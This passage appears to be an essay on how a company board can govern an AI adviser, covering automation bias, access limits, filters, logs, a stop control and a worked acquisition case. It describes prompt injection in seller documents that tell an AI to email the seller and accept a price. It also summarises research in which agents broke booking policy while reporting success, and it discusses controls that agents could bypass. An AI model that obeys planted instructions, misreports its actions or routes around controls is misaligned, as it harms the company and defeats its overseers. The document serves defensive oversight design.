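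The cadets' training may have helped, but the design of the task may have helped too. Everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, and could check it by comparing the picture with a guide. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites other research showing that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

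It is hard to know where directors would fall between these results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not, and that the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. A medical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign in doctors' notes that they were copying a chatbot's assessments. Directors' experience and legal duties should make them careful. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer more to AI when its output is hard to verify, and a forecast of an acquisition's profits is much harder to verify than the shape of an aircraft's wing.

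### What independent judgement is worth

Suppose each of a board's five directors judges a proposal correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that exactly three are right is 31%, that exactly four are right is 36%, and that all five are right is 17%. These add up to an 84% chance that the majority is right, compared with 70% for any one director.

Suppose the board has an AI adviser that is right 80% of the time, more often than any single director. If all five directors follow it, the board is also right only 80% of the time, because they have replaced five useful opinions with one.

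| How the directors use the adviser | Chance that the board is right |
|---|---|
| They ignore it | 84% |
| All five always follow it | 80% |
| Each director follows it half the time, at random | 83% |
| They follow it only when they are split three to two | 88% |

The last row assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the directors'. It shows that a good adviser can help a board that has already formed its own views. But the directors would split three to two in 44% of cases, and if they always followed the adviser then, it would in effect have a casting vote. To keep the role advisory, they would have to treat a close split as a reason to examine the adviser's arguments, even though always following it would give the best result in this example.

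Real directors do not make mistakes independently, so the true figure for the first row is probably lower. The five directors would also do better by blindly following an adviser that was right 90% of the time than by deciding without one, but few boards could show that their adviser was that good.

### The written terms and what the system may read

The board should first agree on written terms for the AI adviser. Schuett and colleagues note that a charter or bylaws typically set out what an ethics board may and must do, and the adviser's terms could go there too. They should state which decisions it may advise on, who operates it, who may change its instructions and which human is responsible for its output. The same terms would suit an observer such as Aiden Insight, or a Swedish company's AI-based board member, if one exists.

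The terms should also forbid the directors from promising to follow the adviser, which might breach their duty not to delegate, and from requiring its approval, which would give it a veto like VITAL's.

Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. An audit committee might likewise stop reading contracts once an AI system reads them. Clear expectations should reduce this risk, so the board could name the director or manager who must still read each important contract.

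The adviser could have read-only copies of the company's accounts, contracts and order book so that it can check management's figures. It should not have access to the directors' private messages or notes. If it knew that one director was worried about debt and another about redundancies, it could give each of them a different argument for the same deal.

The secretary should keep a list of everything the system has read. Documents from outsiders need particular care, because they may contain hidden text that the system treats as an instruction. A seller could use this technique, known as prompt injection, to try to obtain a favourable analysis.

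### When the system may speak and what it may say

If the AI adviser speaks only when a director asks it to, the humans keep control of the discussion, but directors can't ask about a problem they haven't noticed. Giving the adviser a fixed slot before each important vote solves this, and everyone knows when to expect the advice.

Letting the system interrupt, as Pippa Begg of Board Intelligence imagines, is riskier. If the software raises a new argument while the chair is summing up, the directors may have no time to examine it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI suggestions that reached doctors while they were still forming hypotheses. It concludes that the value of such advice may depend on how it fits into the doctors' reasoning as well as on the model's capability.

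A board could reasonably let the system interrupt only when somebody makes a factual claim that a document contradicts. The system could send a short alert to the chair, who would decide whether to read it out. The other directors should be able to see every alert before the vote, so that the chair can't hide awkward ones.

An advisory role also needs limits on whether the AI may recommend decisions or only provide analysis. In an analysis, the AI might report that a supplier's largest contract ends in March, while in a recommendation it might advise the board to reject the supplier's offer. For large decisions, analysis alone is probably better because the directors have to work out what follows from it. Recommendations may be acceptable for decisions such as choosing a bank deposit, where the board can check how good earlier recommendations were.

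*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Each claim the AI makes should therefore come with a document and page number that a director can open in a few seconds.

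The adviser should also give its uncertainty as a range, such as first-year sales of $8 million to $11 million with 80% confidence. The board can then compare the ranges with actual results. About 16 of 20 such ranges should contain the actual result. If only nine do, the directors will know that the adviser is overconfident.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest a word limit. A long analysis can go into the board papers a week before the meeting, so that directors have time to check it. During the meeting, the board could limit the system to about 50 words at a time, close to the length at which AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters. This might cut something useful, but directors can ask for more detail.

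### Recording the directors' views first

Before seeing the adviser's analysis, each director should write down how they would vote, their main reason and an estimate of the most important number. The software can withhold the analysis until everyone has answered. The directors could then discuss the proposal among themselves, hear the adviser, discuss it again and vote.

Talking to one another first may be useful in itself. In the share-price experiment described earlier, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025, *Research*) found that executives who talked to their peers became more cautious and predicted better than before.

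The main objection is that people may defend what they have already written. The cadets answered first and then rejected a lot of correct advice, although they may just have trusted their own eyes. A board can make it easier for directors to change their minds by keeping their first answers private until after the vote. This would spare them embarrassment, and the secretary could still count how many had moved towards the adviser's view.

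Feedback should help with both kinds of mistake. Shaw and Nave's participants were far more likely to override wrong answers when they were rewarded for accuracy and learned immediately whether they were right. A board rarely finds out that quickly, but it could practise on old proposals whose results are known, with errors deliberately added to some of the adviser's analyses.

### Prompts, filters and permissions

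A board can try to keep an AI system from emailing staff in at least three ways. It can put the rule in the prompt, the instructions the model reads. It can add a filter, a separate program that checks the system's output and blocks forbidden messages. Or it can give the system no email account. Only the last makes emailing impossible, provided the system can't get access to another account.

Prompts are the weakest of these because they depend on the model applying the rule every time. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using AI agents that handled simulated airline bookings. The agents had a written policy, but the booking software carried out any properly formatted request, even one the policy prohibited. In 78% of a small, cheap model's failures, the booking records were wrong but no error message appeared. An agent could cancel a ticket it was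 not allowed to cancel and report success.

The researchers then added fixed checks, called gates. Before a cancellation, for example, a short program looked up the fare and the flight and blocked the request if the policy forbade it. With the gates, the agent completed 42% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%, and a repeat with new runs found almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test. Today's models may break fewer rules, but a fixed check doesn't depend on how good the model is.

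The checks also helped against deception. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Agents without the checks handled this correctly in at most one of 16 attempts, while agents with them did so every time, because the program read the booking record instead of relying on what the customer said. Similarly, if a program checked the chair's list of approvals, a manager who falsely told a board's adviser that the chair had approved access to a file would fail.

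But fixed checks can be badly written. The cancellation check blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while a check on baggage blocked 42 requests, 40 of which were legitimate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured similar checks on the same benchmark and found no significant effect. A board's technical staff should therefore test each check on ordinary requests as well as forbidden ones.

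They should also decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the request go ahead, to avoid blocking legitimate work. A board should block the request instead, because losing the adviser for an afternoon is much less serious than letting it send a message nobody has checked.

Filters that use an AI model can handle vaguer rules, such as a ban on pressuring a director. *PolicyGuide* (2026) has a model examine the conversation and the policy before the agent replies. But the agent uses the same model, so the filter may make the same mistakes. Asking the agent to criticise its own plan is weaker still. *Think Before You Act* (2026) points out that self-criticism does not by itself check whether an action complies with a policy.

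Many systems combine fixed rules with a language model. *ActGov* (2026) gives an agent only the permissions its current task requires and checks each proposed action against security rules. It uses a language model only to classify certain facts, such as where information came from. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a program verifies the code that enforces a policy, but in the experiments a language model supplied the facts the code needed. A correct rule can still give the wrong answer if the model gets the facts wrong.

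Even a perfect check cannot stop an action that bypasses it. *guardscope* (2026) identifies 15 routes by which an AI agent's decision can take effect and shows that a control can examine only the actions that pass through it. If a board blocks its AI adviser's email but lets it run programs on the company's computers, one of those programs might send the message.

The adviser might also ask another AI agent to act for it, or a company's AI purchasing agent might treat the adviser's analysis as an order to buy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system that tracks how one agent's actions depend on another's and applies fixed rules across them. A board could avoid most of this complexity by sending the adviser's output only to a screen that humans read.

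### Logs, the stop control and new versions

The log should record the model's version, its instructions, the documents it read, everything it wrote and every action that a check blocked. It has to be stored where the system cannot alter it. The company secretary could keep it with the minutes, and a second person, perhaps the head of internal audit, could hold a copy in case the secretary or a manager changed the original.

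The chair should be able to stop the adviser at any time. The stop control should cut off the adviser's access and end the session, because the model might not follow a typed request to stop. Stopping it would not affect the quorum or the vote. A chair might use the control to silence unwelcome analysis, so the log should record each use and the reason. A majority of the directors should be able to overrule the chair and turn the adviser back on.

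A new version of the model needs fresh approval, even if the supplier describes the change as minor. The board's staff could give both versions the same 20 old proposals and compare their answers. They would need to ask each question several times, since the models in the proxy-contest test often changed their answers without any update. They should also retest the software checks. Reddy and colleagues chose theirs using the cheaper model, and on three tasks those checks made the stronger model do worse.

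### One acquisition from start to finish

A hypothetical bicycle company with five directors and an AI adviser is considering buying a gear maker for $40 million.

1. **Version check.** Two weeks before the meeting, the company secretary starts the adviser. The software confirms that it is the version the board approved. If the supplier had changed the model overnight, the adviser would not have started.

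2. **Documents.** The secretary gives it read-only access to management's proposal, the gear maker's accounts and the bicycle company's purchase records. The adviser tries to open a folder of directors' emails, but it has no permission to do so. The attempt goes into the log.

3. **Hidden instructions.** One of the seller's documents contains hidden text telling any AI reader to email the seller and accept the price. The adviser drafts the email but has no way to send it or sign anything. The secretary finds the draft in the log and tells the chair.

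4. **First views.** Each director privately records a vote, a reason and an estimate of the gear maker's sales next year. Three favour the purchase and two oppose it. The software releases the adviser's analysis only after all five have answered.

5. **Analysis.** A filter rejects the first draft because one claim has no source. The second draft notes that management expects the gear maker's sales to grow by 10%. The bicycle company accounts for a quarter of those sales, and its purchases fell by 8% last year. If they fall by 8% again, the other customers will have to buy 16% more to meet the forecast. The draft gives page numbers for the figures and makes no recommendation.

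6. **Discussion.** The directors talk for half an hour without the adviser. When the finance director says that the gear maker has no debt, an alert appears on the chair's screen: page 41 of the accounts lists a $6 million loan. The chair reads it out, the directors open page 41, and the finance director admits that she missed it.

7. **Vote.** The $40 million price assumed that the gear maker had no debt, so the chair proposes offering $34 million. Four directors vote in favour and one against. The voting software accepts votes only from the five directors, and the chair signs the offer.

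8. **Follow-up.** A year later, the secretary compares everyone's sales estimates with the actual figure and sends the directors the results.

Every check worked, but the board may still have made a mistake. The directors spent most of the meeting on the loan because the adviser had raised it, and nobody asked whether the gear maker's best engineers would stay after the sale. The adviser had no document about the engineers, so it didn't raise the question.

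### What software can guarantee

Software is best at enforcing rules that require no interpretation. For example, a program can check whether a document is on a list, but not whether an argument is fair.

| Limit | Can software guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| The adviser casts no vote | Yes, if only the directors' own accounts can vote |
| It cannot sign, pay or send instructions | Yes, if it has no such tools and no other route to them |
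| It reads only approved documents | Yes, if every request goes through the permission check |
| It speaks only at set times and for a set length | Yes, on the board's own system |
| Its claims have sources | Partly; a program can check that a page exists, but not always that it supports the claim |
| Its stated uncertainty is accurate | No; only a record of past results can show this |
| Directors form their own views first | Partly; they may have asked another chatbot at home |
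| It has no undue influence | No |

Even the first four depend on the people who run the software, because an administrator who can change the permissions can also give the adviser an email account. Two people should therefore have to approve any such change, and at least one of them should not report to the chief executive.

Undue influence is hard to define. If an AI adviser points out a real $6 million loan and a director changes her vote, it has influenced her only by helping her understand the deal. If she changes her vote because the adviser sounded certain, she has given up her own judgement. The log would look much the same in both cases.

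A board can still track how often its directors change their minds to match the adviser. Suppose that over two years the directors' first views differed from the adviser's conclusion 40 times, and the final vote went the adviser's way in 38 of those cases. The adviser may have been right every time. But if the directors can't explain in their own words why they changed their minds, they have probably been obeying it, and the chair should suspend the adviser until they can decide without it.
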